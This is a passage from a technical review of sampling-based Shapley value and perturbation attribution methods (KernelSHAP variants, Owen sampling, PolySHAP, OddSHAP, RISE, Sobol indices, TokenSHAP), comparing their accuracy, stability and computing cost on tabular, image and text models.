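For feature A in the film-review model, stratifying groups the draws by how many other features are already visible. Revealing A changes the score by 1 when no other feature is visible, by 0.5 on average when one is, and by 0 when both are. The variance of a single random draw is 0.25. Stratifying removes the two thirds of it that comes from differences between these three averages, which leaves about 0.083.

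Drawing more from groups with more variation reduces the error further, but the explainer has to estimate the variation from a pilot run. With many features and a small budget, there may also be too few draws to cover every subset size for every feature, unless the method shares scores between features, as Stratified SVARM does.

### Avoiding repeats

Drawing the same subset twice adds no information about the model. If an explainer draws half of all subsets uniformly and without repeats, the variance is half what it would be with repeats allowed. With dozens of features, evaluating half of all subsets is unrealistic, and repeats are rare overall.

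Repeated draws are common among the smallest and largest subsets. With 50 features, about 2,280 of every 10,000 KernelSHAP draws fall on the 100 subsets with 1 or 49 visible features. It is better to evaluate each of those 100 subsets once and use the remaining evaluations on other subsets.

The shap library works this way, as Olsen and Jullum (2024) describe in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*. It starts with the smallest and largest subsets and includes every subset of a given size once the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to find them all. With ten features and a budget of 100, it evaluates all 20 subsets with one or nine visible features and draws the other 80 at random. It would need a budget of 268 to also include all subsets with two or eight visible features.

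Repeats cause another problem in the original KernelSHAP, which draws until it has enough distinct subsets and then weights each by the number of times it came up. Two subsets of the same size can therefore get different weights by luck. Olsen and Jullum replace the random count with its expected value, given that the subset came up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing the subset and L is the number of draws, this weight is

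$$\frac{Lp}{1 - (1-p)^L}$$

With ten features and 100 draws, a subset with one visible feature gets a weight of 2.27 and a subset with five gets 1.01. Using p itself as the weight performed poorly unless the sample contained nearly every subset, because it does not account for the missing subsets having a weight of zero.

In tests on tabular data, their best version needed 5% to 50% fewer evaluations than the shap library for the same accuracy. It combined these weights, adjusted for pairing, with the library's full coverage of small and large subsets. It also paired subsets containing exactly half the features, which the library did not do.

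### Evenly spread orders and the bias in Owen sampling

More even coverage can also reduce the error of permutation sampling. A simple scheme rotates one random order so that each feature occupies each position once. In the model where any one of 50 features is enough, the 50 rotations give each feature full credit exactly once, so the estimates are exact after about 2,450 evaluations.

Placing each feature in each position equally often can still leave an error. For the film-review model, the three rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. A comes before B in two of them, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. Adding the reversed orders corrects this.

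*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper, Frank and Holmes, 2022) presents more general methods. One measures how similar two orders are by counting the pairs of features they rank differently, then picks each new order to fill gaps left by the earlier ones. Another spreads points evenly over a sphere and converts each point to an order. In the paper's experiments, these methods gave smaller errors than independent random orders for the same number of evaluations.

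Even spacing can go wrong if the explainer never varies it. Owen sampling, which Okhrati and Lipani proposed in 2021, uses another formula for the Shapley value:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_q\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right] dq$$

Here S includes each of the other features independently with probability q. The original algorithm uses a fixed grid of values for q and averages the results. Pollmann and Staudacher show that the fixed grid makes the algorithm biased, because a sum over the grid generally doesn't equal the integral.

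The bias can be large. Suppose revealing any one of 50 features is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. If each of the other 49 features is revealed with probability q, revealing a given feature changes the score with probability (1 − q)^49. The correct value is the integral of this over q from 0 to 1, which is 0.02. But the average over the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1 is about 0.091, almost all of it from q = 0. Drawing more subsets at each value doesn't remove this bias, because the estimate converges to 0.091.

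Choosing q at random removes the bias. Pollmann and Staudacher also propose an unbiased stratified method, which did better on practical problems than both the original algorithm and the version with random q.

### Polynomial surrogates

Better sampling leaves the surrogate unchanged, and a linear surrogate cannot represent interactions. PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, adds a term for each chosen group T of two or more features. The term counts only if the whole group is visible:

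$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i + \sum_{T \subseteq S} \beta_T$$

After fitting the coefficients with KernelSHAP's weights and constraint, PolySHAP divides each interaction equally among its members:

$$a_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

The film-review score is 1 if A is visible, plus 1 if B is visible, minus 1 if both are. Splitting the interaction of −1 equally between A and B leaves each with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

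Each pair or group of three included in the regression adds a coefficient, and the regression needs more evaluations than it has coefficients. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Since pairing already accounts for all two-feature interactions without extra terms, PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes groups of three. In tests on 15 models with 8 to 101 features, groups of three gave the lowest errors on several of the smaller tabular data sets. The tests used at most 20,000 evaluations, which with 60 or more features was enough to include only a small share of these groups, and the gains were modest.

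### Tree surrogates and consistency

Decision trees can represent interactions among features without a separate term for each possible group, and their exact Shapley values are fast to compute. An explainer can therefore fit trees to the sampled scores as a proxy for the model and return the trees' Shapley values.

Such a proxy may stay wrong however many evaluations it uses. An estimator is consistent if its error disappears as the sample grows to include all 2^d subsets. KernelSHAP is consistent because fitting it to all subsets gives the exact Shapley values. PolySHAP is also consistent, because the best linear fit to the best polynomial fit is the same as the best linear fit to the original scores. Adding polynomial terms therefore does not change the values it converges to.

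Trees fitted in the usual way lack this property. Suppose the proxy for the film-review model is a single tree with one split, fitted to all eight scores. Splitting on A or on B works equally well, so suppose it splits on A. It then predicts 1 when A is visible and 0.5 when A is hidden, which gives A a Shapley value of 0.5 and B a value of 0. The explainer has already evaluated every subset, so more sampling can't correct B's value. A larger tree would correct it, but with many features the trees an explainer can fit are usually much simpler than the model.

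RegressionMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, adds a correction. With u as the trees' prediction, it computes

$$\hat{a}(v) = a(u) + \hat{a}(v - u)$$

The method calculates the first term, the trees' Shapley values, exactly. It estimates the second by averaging the leftover scores, which are the parts of the sampled subsets' scores that the trees failed to predict. When the trees fit well, these leftovers are small, so averaging them adds little noise. Even if the fit is poor, the second term corrects the trees' errors as the sample grows. In the example with one split, the leftover score has Shapley values of 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding these to the tree's values of 0.5 and 0 gives 0.5 for each.

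### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to decide which interactions belong in a regression. Its terms have a different form from PolySHAP's. For a group T, the term is

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

A group's term is 1 if an even number of the group's features are visible and −1 otherwise. Replacing S with its complement reverses the term's sign if the group has an odd number of features and doesn't change it otherwise. The regression can therefore leave out every group of two, four or six features, because their terms belong to the even part. PolySHAP's terms mix odd and even parts, so PolySHAP can't leave any out this way.

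The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw complementary pairs of subsets without repeats, with every subset size equally likely, and evaluate them.
2. Fit an ensemble of trees to the scores.
3. Extract from the trees the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. Keep enough of them to bring the total number of terms, including one for each single feature, to about m/10.
4. Fit these terms to the odd part of the scores, using one row for each pair and requiring the attributions to add up to the right total.
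5. Convert the coefficients into Shapley values, again dividing each interaction equally among its members.

With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values without correction. Otherwise, a poor choice of interactions makes the estimates less accurate, but they still approach the exact values as the sample grows.

The regression's accuracy depends on how many interactions it includes. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, its error was at least six times smaller than LeverageSHAP's, and 62 times smaller on one data set. With one term for every two evaluations, the regression began to fit noise and its advantage shrank.

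### A benchmark at about 100 evaluations per feature

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared these methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models, four of which are in the table. DistilBERT, a language model, classified the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews. The vision transformer (ViT) classified photographs divided into a 4 × 4 grid. The cancer and crime models are tree ensembles trained on tabular data.

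The figures are mean squared errors, in millionths for the first three models. The models' outputs have different scales, so the errors can be compared only within a column.

| Method | DistilBERT, d = 14 | ViT, d = 16 | Cancer, d = 30 | Crime, d = 101 (not in millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 11,126 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 750 | 120 | 22,000 | 36 |
| SVARM | 370 | 57 | 3,500 | 15 |
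| Permutation sampling | 620 | 120 | 110 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 77 | 35 | 32 | 0.75 |
| Trees without correction | 360 | 46 | 420 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 10 | 300 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Fixed factorial design | 1,600 | 530 | 0.64 | not reported |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight models (1.5), followed by RegressionMSR (2.6) and LeverageSHAP (3.25). On DistilBERT, OddSHAP's squared error was about one-thirteenth that of permutation sampling. By the square-root law, permutation sampling would need about 19,000 evaluations to match it, more than the 16,384 needed to compute the exact values.

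The correction also reduced the tree proxy's error by a factor of 12 on DistilBERT and 9 on the crime data, but by less than a third on the cancer data.

The results for the tabular models probably overstate the accuracy of methods that use trees. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco point out that RegressionMSR has a built-in advantage when it explains a model made of trees, and OddSHAP uses trees to choose its interactions. The two neural networks are a fairer test. LeverageSHAP's squared error on them was 1.7 and 2.7 times OddSHAP's, compared with 7.6 times on the cancer data. RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on both networks.

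PolySHAP's results varied in a similar way. With groups of up to three features, it did no better than LeverageSHAP on either neural network, but its error was about 1,000 times smaller on a 15-feature tree model of property prices.

The last row of the table shows the method from *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values Through Fractional Factorial Designs* (Zhou, Mee and colleagues, 2025). It evaluates a fixed list of subsets, chosen to separate the effects of small groups of features, and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the cancer model, but 35 and 41 times larger than OddSHAP's on DistilBERT and the vision transformer.

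To find out why, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues used 100,000 evaluations per model to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from interactions of each size. Interactions among more than five features contributed almost nothing in the tree models but a substantial share in the neural networks, where the design's assumption was therefore false. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that uses random sampling to correct the bias. It reduced the error on the vision transformer from 530 to 68 but made results worse on almost every other model.

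The fixed design is therefore a good choice for a model whose interactions are known to be small. It is risky for an unfamiliar neural network because its list of subsets cannot be adjusted in response to the scores. The list also grows with the square of the number of features, which makes the method less practical for large inputs.

### The computing cost of the fit

Comparing methods only by their number of evaluations favours the richer surrogates, because it ignores the time needed to fit them. OddSHAP increases both the rows and the terms of its regression in proportion to the number of evaluations. The regression time grows in proportion to the number of rows and to the square of the number of terms, so doubling the evaluations makes the regression take about eight times as long. Above 10,000 evaluations, the regression accounted for nearly all of OddSHAP's running time, excluding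 the evaluations themselves. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for larger budgets.

Fitting time matters less when the model is slow to evaluate. OddSHAP took about as long as RegressionMSR and longer than LeverageSHAP or permutation sampling. But in a simulation where each evaluation took a millisecond, OddSHAP was still the most accurate method for a given total running time once the budget was large enough to include interactions. When each evaluation took a second, fitting time was negligible.

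## Images

Many classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. Even hiding one pixel at a time can take several hours per image, according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), and sampling combinations of pixels would take far longer. Image explainers therefore hide whole regions. Using patches of 10 × 10 pixels reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of 100 but makes the map coarser.

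### Superpixels

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that LIME usually divides an image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. A segmentation algorithm draws these borders before the explainer runs the model. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same attribution, so if the model relies on only part of a superpixel, the attribution map cannot show which part.

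Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps in their tests to superpixels. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the average area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.122 for LIME and 0.108 for RISE. But LIME used only 1,000 samples per image, while RISE used 8,000. On VGG16, an older network for which RISE used 4,000 masks, the gap was smaller, with 0.101 for LIME and 0.098 for RISE. These tests cannot separate the effect of the regions' shape from that of RISE's larger number of samples.

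### How RISE builds a mask

RISE hides the cells of a random grid and ignores the image's content when it places them. It builds each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, where each cell is 1 with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 × 32. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between cells, so the mask changes gradually from 0 to 1.
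3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

RISE then multiplies the image by the mask, which dims some areas completely and others partly.

Petsiuk and colleagues give several reasons for this design. Masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which slight changes to pixel values greatly change the model's output. Enlarging the masks gradually avoids sharp edges, which a classifier might mistake for part of an object, and gives a smooth map. The random shift makes the masking more flexible. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows that without the shift, the grid lines remain visible in the finished map even when the masks are blurred.

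The finished map has a value for every pixel, but it can't show much more detail than the grid because neighbouring pixels have almost the same mask value in every evaluation. A finer grid shows more detail but needs more masks. Sakowicz found that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while grids with more than 12 cells per side give noisy maps unless there are more than 10,000 masks.

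Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose these numbers empirically and did not report the sampling error of individual maps. They acknowledge that RISE requires a lot of computation and that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects vary in size. But each evaluation returns the probabilities of all classes, so the same 8,000 evaluations can produce a separate map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

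### A convergence test on 1,000 photographs

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether RISE's maps converge. They ran RISE three times on ResNet-50's prediction for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, using independent masks and up to 32,768 masks per run, about four times the recommended number. They counted a map as converged if the Euclidean distance between the runs (the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels) was below 2,000. With each grid cell visible with probability 0.5, the maps converged for only 389 of the 1,000 images.

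The number of images that passed depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at 2,000, the peak of a histogram of the distances for 1,000 images, then checked by eye that maps with distances below it looked alike. A threshold at the peak will fail many images however accurate the maps are. With four times as many masks per run, the distances would roughly halve and the peak would move to about 1,000. A new threshold there would fail about the same share of images as before, but if the threshold stayed at 2,000, every image with an earlier distance below about 4,000 would pass.

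The threshold is also hard to translate into an error in the attributions. RISE's values are average probabilities, so two maps of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most a few hundred apart. A threshold of 2,000 implies that Brunke and colleagues rescaled the maps, but their description omits the scale. If they multiplied all maps by the same number, the test was harder for images with high scores. An image with an average score of 0.9 would have three times as much noise from RISE's expected counts as one with an average of 0.3. If they instead stretched each map to the same range, the test was harder for images with nearly flat maps, because stretching magnifies their noise.

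One of the images that failed shows several goldfish. Its three maps still disagreed after 32,768 masks at p = 0.5. They converged at p = 0.1, but only near the end of the run. Brunke and colleagues suggest that hiding half of the image almost always leaves at least one goldfish visible, so nearly every mask gets a high score. The earlier model, where any one visible feature is enough, has the same redundancy. Hiding 90% of the image hides all the fish more often, so the scores vary more with the choice of mask.

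The change may also have reduced the noise from the expected counts. This noise falls if the average score drops to less than a third, which could easily happen when only a tenth of the image is visible. The lower distance therefore does not prove that the map at p = 0.1 is clearer relative to its noise. That map also measures something different, namely a pixel's importance when most of the image is hidden.

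Brunke and colleagues conclude that the available perturbation methods are unreliable and should not be used in practice. A pass rate with this threshold cannot support so strong a conclusion, but their test does show that 8,000 masks are not always enough. Even for a photograph of a bull mastiff whose results eventually converged, some pairs of runs were still above the threshold at 8,000 masks.

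### A measure that makes the maps look identical

In a thesis, Sakowicz reached almost the opposite result with a different measure. Sakowicz ran RISE with its original settings three times on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and compared the runs using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The average was 0.9996 for ResNet50 with 8,000 masks and 0.9994 for VGG16 with 4,000. Images with five or more objects scored as high as those with one, so the goldfish problem did not appear.

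SSIM is not sensitive enough for this purpose. Every value in a RISE map is an average score, so two maps of the same image share a high overall level even when their details differ. In a smaller test on 200 images, the average SSIM between runs was already about 0.96 with 100 masks, but more masks still improved the maps considerably. For images with a single object, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.125 with 100 masks to 0.091 with 4,000. At 4,000 masks, SSIM was 0.999, but the area still had a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs, about 14% of its average.

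Sakowicz compared maps made from 50,000 masks on a 7 × 7 grid with 5% of the cells visible. SSIM was 0.999 and the Spearman correlation was 0.994, but agreement was lower, at 0.879, on a measure based on the direction of local edges.

### Different baselines, different converged maps

Brunke and colleagues also tested how the baseline affects maps that had already converged by their criterion. They used 16,384 masks and replaced the hidden areas with black, grey, white, a heavily blurred copy of the image, or the value that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing. For ResNet-50, this value is the average colour of the training images.

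The maps changed substantially with the baseline. In a photograph of a group, RISE highlighted more people with one baseline than with another. In a photograph of a bird, the highlighted area moved from the left wing to the feet. More masks would not remove these differences, because each baseline defines a different score function and each map converges to the exact attributions for its own baseline.

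Changing the baseline in the deletion test can also reverse the ranking of two explainers. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activations and gradients, on a photograph of a flamingo. Which method did better depended on whether the test replaced pixels with the average colour or with blur.

### Agreement between independent runs on weather maps

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) adapts RISE to Aurora, a model that forecasts weather from global maps of temperature, humidity and other variables. Its masks start from an 18 × 36 grid (648 cells) and hide parts of one variable at a time, so each variable needs its own set of evaluations.

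They also replaced RISE's formula with a regression. The attribution of a point on the map is the slope of a line fitted to the scores, with the point's mask value as the input. For masks of zeros and ones, this slope equals the mean score when the point is kept minus the mean score when it is hidden, with each mean computed using the actual number of masks in that group.

Koprolin and colleagues report two correlations for runs of 32 to 1,024 masks. The first is between maps from independent sets of masks. The second, which they call self-correlation but don't define, appears to be between a run's map at each stage and its final map.

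| Comparison | 32 masks | 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent runs, measured | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| A run and its own final map, measured | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| A run and its own final map, if the maps were pure noise | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The self-correlation is misleading because the two maps share masks. At 1,024 masks, the map is the final map, so the correlation must be 1.00 whether the map is accurate or not. At 512 masks, the map already uses half of the final map's data. Even if the maps contained only noise, the correlation between the map after n masks and the final map after N masks would be √(n/N), or 0.71 at 512 masks.

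A simple model explains all the measured values. Suppose each map is the exact pattern plus noise, and the noise variance falls in proportion to 1/n. Let k be the noise variance of a single mask divided by the variance of the exact pattern across the map. The correlation between two independent runs is then

$$r_n = \frac{1}{1 + k/n}$$

and the correlation between a run and its own final map is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_n}{r_N}}$$

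The measured correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives k ≈ 482. With this k, the model predicts 0.06 for independent runs at 32 masks and 0.30 for the self-correlation, both of which match the measured values. It also implies that independent runs would need about 9,200 masks to reach a correlation of 0.95. This estimate is rough because the published correlations are averages over a few test cases, but it shows that 1,024 masks are far too few to produce a stable map.

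### Sobol indices

Other methods try to produce equally good maps with fewer evaluations. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measure how much of the variation in the score involves each region. Engineers and physicists have long used Sobol indices to measure the influence of a model's inputs. The total Sobol index of region i is

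$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_i(v)\right]}{\text{Var}(v)}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains when every region except i is fixed, averaged over the possible settings of the others. In the film-review example, the score has a variance of 3/16 over the eight subsets. Feature A changes the score only when B is hidden, which is true of half the subsets. The remaining variance is 1/4 in those subsets and 0 in the rest, so the numerator is 1/8 and A's index is 2/3. B's index is also 2/3, and C's is 0. The indices add up to more than 1 because those of A and B both include the interaction between them.

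The estimation works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of N masks, A and B. Mask values can be anything from 0 to 1, so regions may be partly dimmed.
2. For each region, make a copy of set A in which that region's values come from set B.
3. Run the model on A, B and all the copies, which takes N(d + 2) evaluations.
4. For each region, average the squared differences between the scores of A and those of its copy, then divide by twice the variance of the scores.

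The masks come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible values more evenly than independent draws. With an 11 × 11 grid and N = 32, the method needs 32 × 123 = 3,936 evaluations, about half of RISE's 8,000. In a test on ResNet50, computing a map took 6.4 seconds, against 13.2 for RISE.

Fel and colleagues measured deletion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50V2, a later version of the network:

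| Method | Evaluations | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 492 | 0.151 |
| Sobol | 984 | 0.140 |
| Sobol | 1,968 | 0.123 |
| Sobol | 2,460 | 0.121 |
| Sobol | 3,936 | 0.121 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.127 |

By this measure, the Sobol method did slightly better than RISE with about a quarter of the evaluations. More than 2,460 evaluations brought almost no further gain. On the insertion curve, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.546 and the Sobol method 0.370, and RISE also scored higher on the other three networks tested. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it tests images that are far from the original. Whether the Sobol method can replace RISE with fewer evaluations therefore depends on which test the user prefers. The two methods also estimate different quantities. Sobol indices have no sign, so a region that lowers the score can look as important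 as one that raises it. A variant adds the sign by hiding each region once.

Fel and colleagues also compared maps from shorter runs of each method with that method's own map from 10,000 evaluations, using 500 images and 7 × 7 masks. After 1,000 evaluations, the Spearman correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 and 0.73. This comparison may favour Sobol because a quasi-random sequence normally starts with the same masks every time, so its short and long runs may share many evaluations, as in the weather example.

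### Irregular regions and dependence measures

Sakowicz tried to improve RISE by changing the shape of the regions. The modified method places random points on the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which produces irregular polygons. It uses many of these layouts for one map. It also replaces any mask that hides everything or nothing, since those masks don't help locate the important regions. Masks that hide everything are common when the grid is coarse and few cells are visible. With a 4 × 4 grid and a 12.5% chance of showing each cell, about 12% of masks hide the whole image.

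In the test on 200 images, both methods used the same amount of blur and replaced uninformative masks. For images with one object, 1,000 polygon masks and 4,000 square-grid masks had nearly equal areas under the deletion curve (0.092 and 0.091) and insertion scores (0.668 and 0.670). The most important pixel fell inside the object's labelled box less often with 1,000 polygon masks (84%) than with 4,000 square-grid masks (87%). Polygon masks also take longer to generate.

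HSIC attribution, which Novello and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the statistical dependence between a region's mask values and the scores. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes it as more efficient than plain averaging over random masks. RISE remains in use, however. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explainers for vision transformers and convolutional networks, includes RISE with thousands of masks and still divides by the expected mask value.

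### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so the patches are natural features to hide. The earlier benchmark on a 4 × 4 grid used 1,705 evaluations, or more than 100 per patch. Results from fewer evaluations can be much less stable.

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tests on ten data sets whether KernelSHAP ranks the same image patches highest when it is rerun with new masks. The model divides each image into 49 patches, and each run used 500 masks per image, about ten per patch. The researchers compared the ten highest-ranked patches from each run by dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in either list. The average was 0.211, which corresponds to about 3.5 shared patches out of ten. Two random lists would share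 about two.

Increasing the second run to 1,000 masks raised the overlap only to 0.233. One reason is that the reference map still came from 500 masks, so even a perfect map would not have matched it fully. Many patches may also have had nearly equal attributions, so that small errors could change the top ten. But the top patch often differed between runs too. With about 300 masks, KernelSHAP's top patch matched the reference's in only about 13% of images.

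The researchers also trained the transformer to produce attributions together with its prediction. The overlap of these attributions with the reference was 0.279, higher than for KernelSHAP with 1,000 masks. The researchers suggest that training on many noisy maps may average out the noise. An explanation took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 257 milliseconds for KernelSHAP with 500 masks, but generating the training maps for 1.28 million images took an estimated 91 hours on one graphics processor.

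Part of the agreement came from patterns that many images share. When the researchers shuffled the training maps among the images, so that each image had the wrong explanation, the model still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation. It achieved only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch, which depends more on each image's content.

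## Text and language models

A short sentence can have so few features that an explainer can evaluate every subset instead of sampling. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain why FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text, gives a score of 0.94 to a sentence about strong earnings this quarter. They treat three phrases as features and replace hidden phrases with neutral wording, such as "financial statement" for "earnings". The fully neutral sentence scores −0.04. Evaluating all eight subsets gives exact Shapley values of 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

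Prompts for language models are often much longer because they include whole documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested its explainer on questions about Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872. If each token is a feature, d can be in the thousands.

### Dependence between words

Removing part of a text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The change in score then reflects both the missing information and the new, false statement that John visits San Francisco.

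Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, argue that masking produces unfamiliar inputs more easily in text than in images, because text consists of discrete words and even small changes can disrupt it. Their method adds random noise to one token's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it) instead of masking the token, and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted next token falls. The noise is weak enough that the prediction stays the same whichever token receives it. The method requires access to the embeddings, which closed models don't provide.

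In tests on six language models and three tasks, Noiser had the highest average faithfulness scores. The faithfulness test may favour Noiser, however, because it blanks out parts of the embeddings, which resembles Noiser's procedure. Hiding one token at a time scored higher on average than LIME on every task, and on one task LIME did worse than a random ranking for three of the six models. LIME may score lower because its masks hide many tokens at once, which distorts the text more.

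### Scoring a fixed answer or generating a new one

For a model that writes text, an explainer can define v(S) in two ways. It can keep the original answer and compute its probability given the masked prompt. The model processes the prompt and answer together, so one forward pass (one run of the network) gives the probability of every answer token. Alternatively, the explainer can have the model generate a new answer from each masked prompt and measure its similarity to the original. This takes a separate pass for each new token, because each token depends on those before it.

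If a processor reads 20,000 tokens a second, scoring a 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,100/20,000 = 0.055 seconds per mask. This assumes that blanks replace the hidden tokens, so the prompt keeps its length. If the processor takes 10 milliseconds to generate each token, generating a 100-token answer takes 1 second, plus 0.05 seconds to read the prompt, or about 19 times as long as scoring.

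| Explanation of the 1,000-token prompt | Evaluations | Scoring | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 masks over its sentences | 32 | 1.8 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Each token hidden once | 1,001 | 55 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Ten masks per token | 10,000 | 9 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 25 random orders of the tokens | about 25,000 | 23 minutes | 7.3 hours |

Both approaches process about the same number of tokens if the software stores its intermediate results. Generating is slower because the processor has to produce the answer one token at a time. Running many masks in parallel reduces the difference in speed.

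Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that explaining an answer with 32 masks takes 32 times as much computation as generating it. That is roughly right for the amount of arithmetic, but in this example the 32 scoring passes take less than twice as long as generating the original answer. The same passes can also explain any sentence of the answer, because they give a probability for each token.

Scoring requires token probabilities, which not every commercial provider supplies (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*). Generating new answers works with any model that returns text, but the scores are noisier. A small change to the prompt can lead to a very different answer (Picov and Goru, 2026, *RoPE-LIME*). If the model chooses its tokens at random, even the same mask can produce different answers, which adds a second source of sampling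 error.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) generates a new answer for each subset of the prompt's tokens. It scores each answer's similarity to the answer for the full prompt by comparing their words, giving rarer words more weight. This measure can miss a reversal of meaning, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share most of their words. A token's attribution is the mean similarity for subsets that include it minus the mean for subsets that omit it. Over all subsets, this difference is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the method's name suggests.

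TokenSHAP always evaluates the prompts that lack exactly one token, then adds a random sample of other subsets. The user sets the sample size as a share of all subsets, so the number of subsets to evaluate still grows exponentially with prompt length. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that the extra subsets made the estimates more accurate only when the share was about 0.4 or higher. At that share, the model must generate about 420,000 answers for a 20-token prompt, which takes about five days at one second each.

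If the model's gradients are available, an explainer can estimate the effect of hiding each token without a separate evaluation for each. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, do this with a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}}{\epsilon}$$

where ε is the acceptable error, and they prove a matching lower bound. The number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The method assumes that the coefficients in a series expansion of the model's output shrink quickly. Like any method that hides one feature at a time, it would give no credit to two passages that state the same fact, even with a perfect estimate.

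### Token rankings and the random seed

Yang, Yin and colleagues gave an early warning that text explanations can be unstable in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023). They explained the predictions of BERT, an early language model, on 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, BERT had to decide how one sentence relates logically to the other. They ran each explanation five times with different random seeds. The table compares the token rankings from different runs.

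| Method and samples | Rank correlation, reviews | Top-five tokens shared, reviews | Seconds per review | Rank correlation, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 |

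According to the paper's introduction, the top tokens take more than 2,000 samples to become stable, but the results don't support such a low figure. At 2,000 samples, two runs on the same review shared only about half of their top five tokens. The correlation was 0.37, below the 0.40 that Yang and colleagues consider acceptable. The noise model used earlier for weather maps suggests that a correlation of 0.95 would take about 89,000 samples. This estimate is rough, since the same model predicts a correlation of 0.30 at 2,000 samples instead of the measured 0.37.

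The introduction also gives KernelSHAP's running time as about 183 seconds per review, but in the results that is the time for permutation sampling. Permutation sampling uses 25 orders, which take about 25 evaluations per token. At KernelSHAP's speed, 184 seconds would allow about 12,000 evaluations.

Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. The squared difference between runs could be small even when the rankings disagreed. For reviews, this difference was 0.00 with 25 samples, 0.82 with 200 and 0.03 with 2,000. With far fewer samples than tokens, the regression probably returned nearly equal attributions, so their order was arbitrary. The peak at 200 resembles the rise in regression's error on CIFAR-10 when the number of useful rows was close to the number of unknowns.

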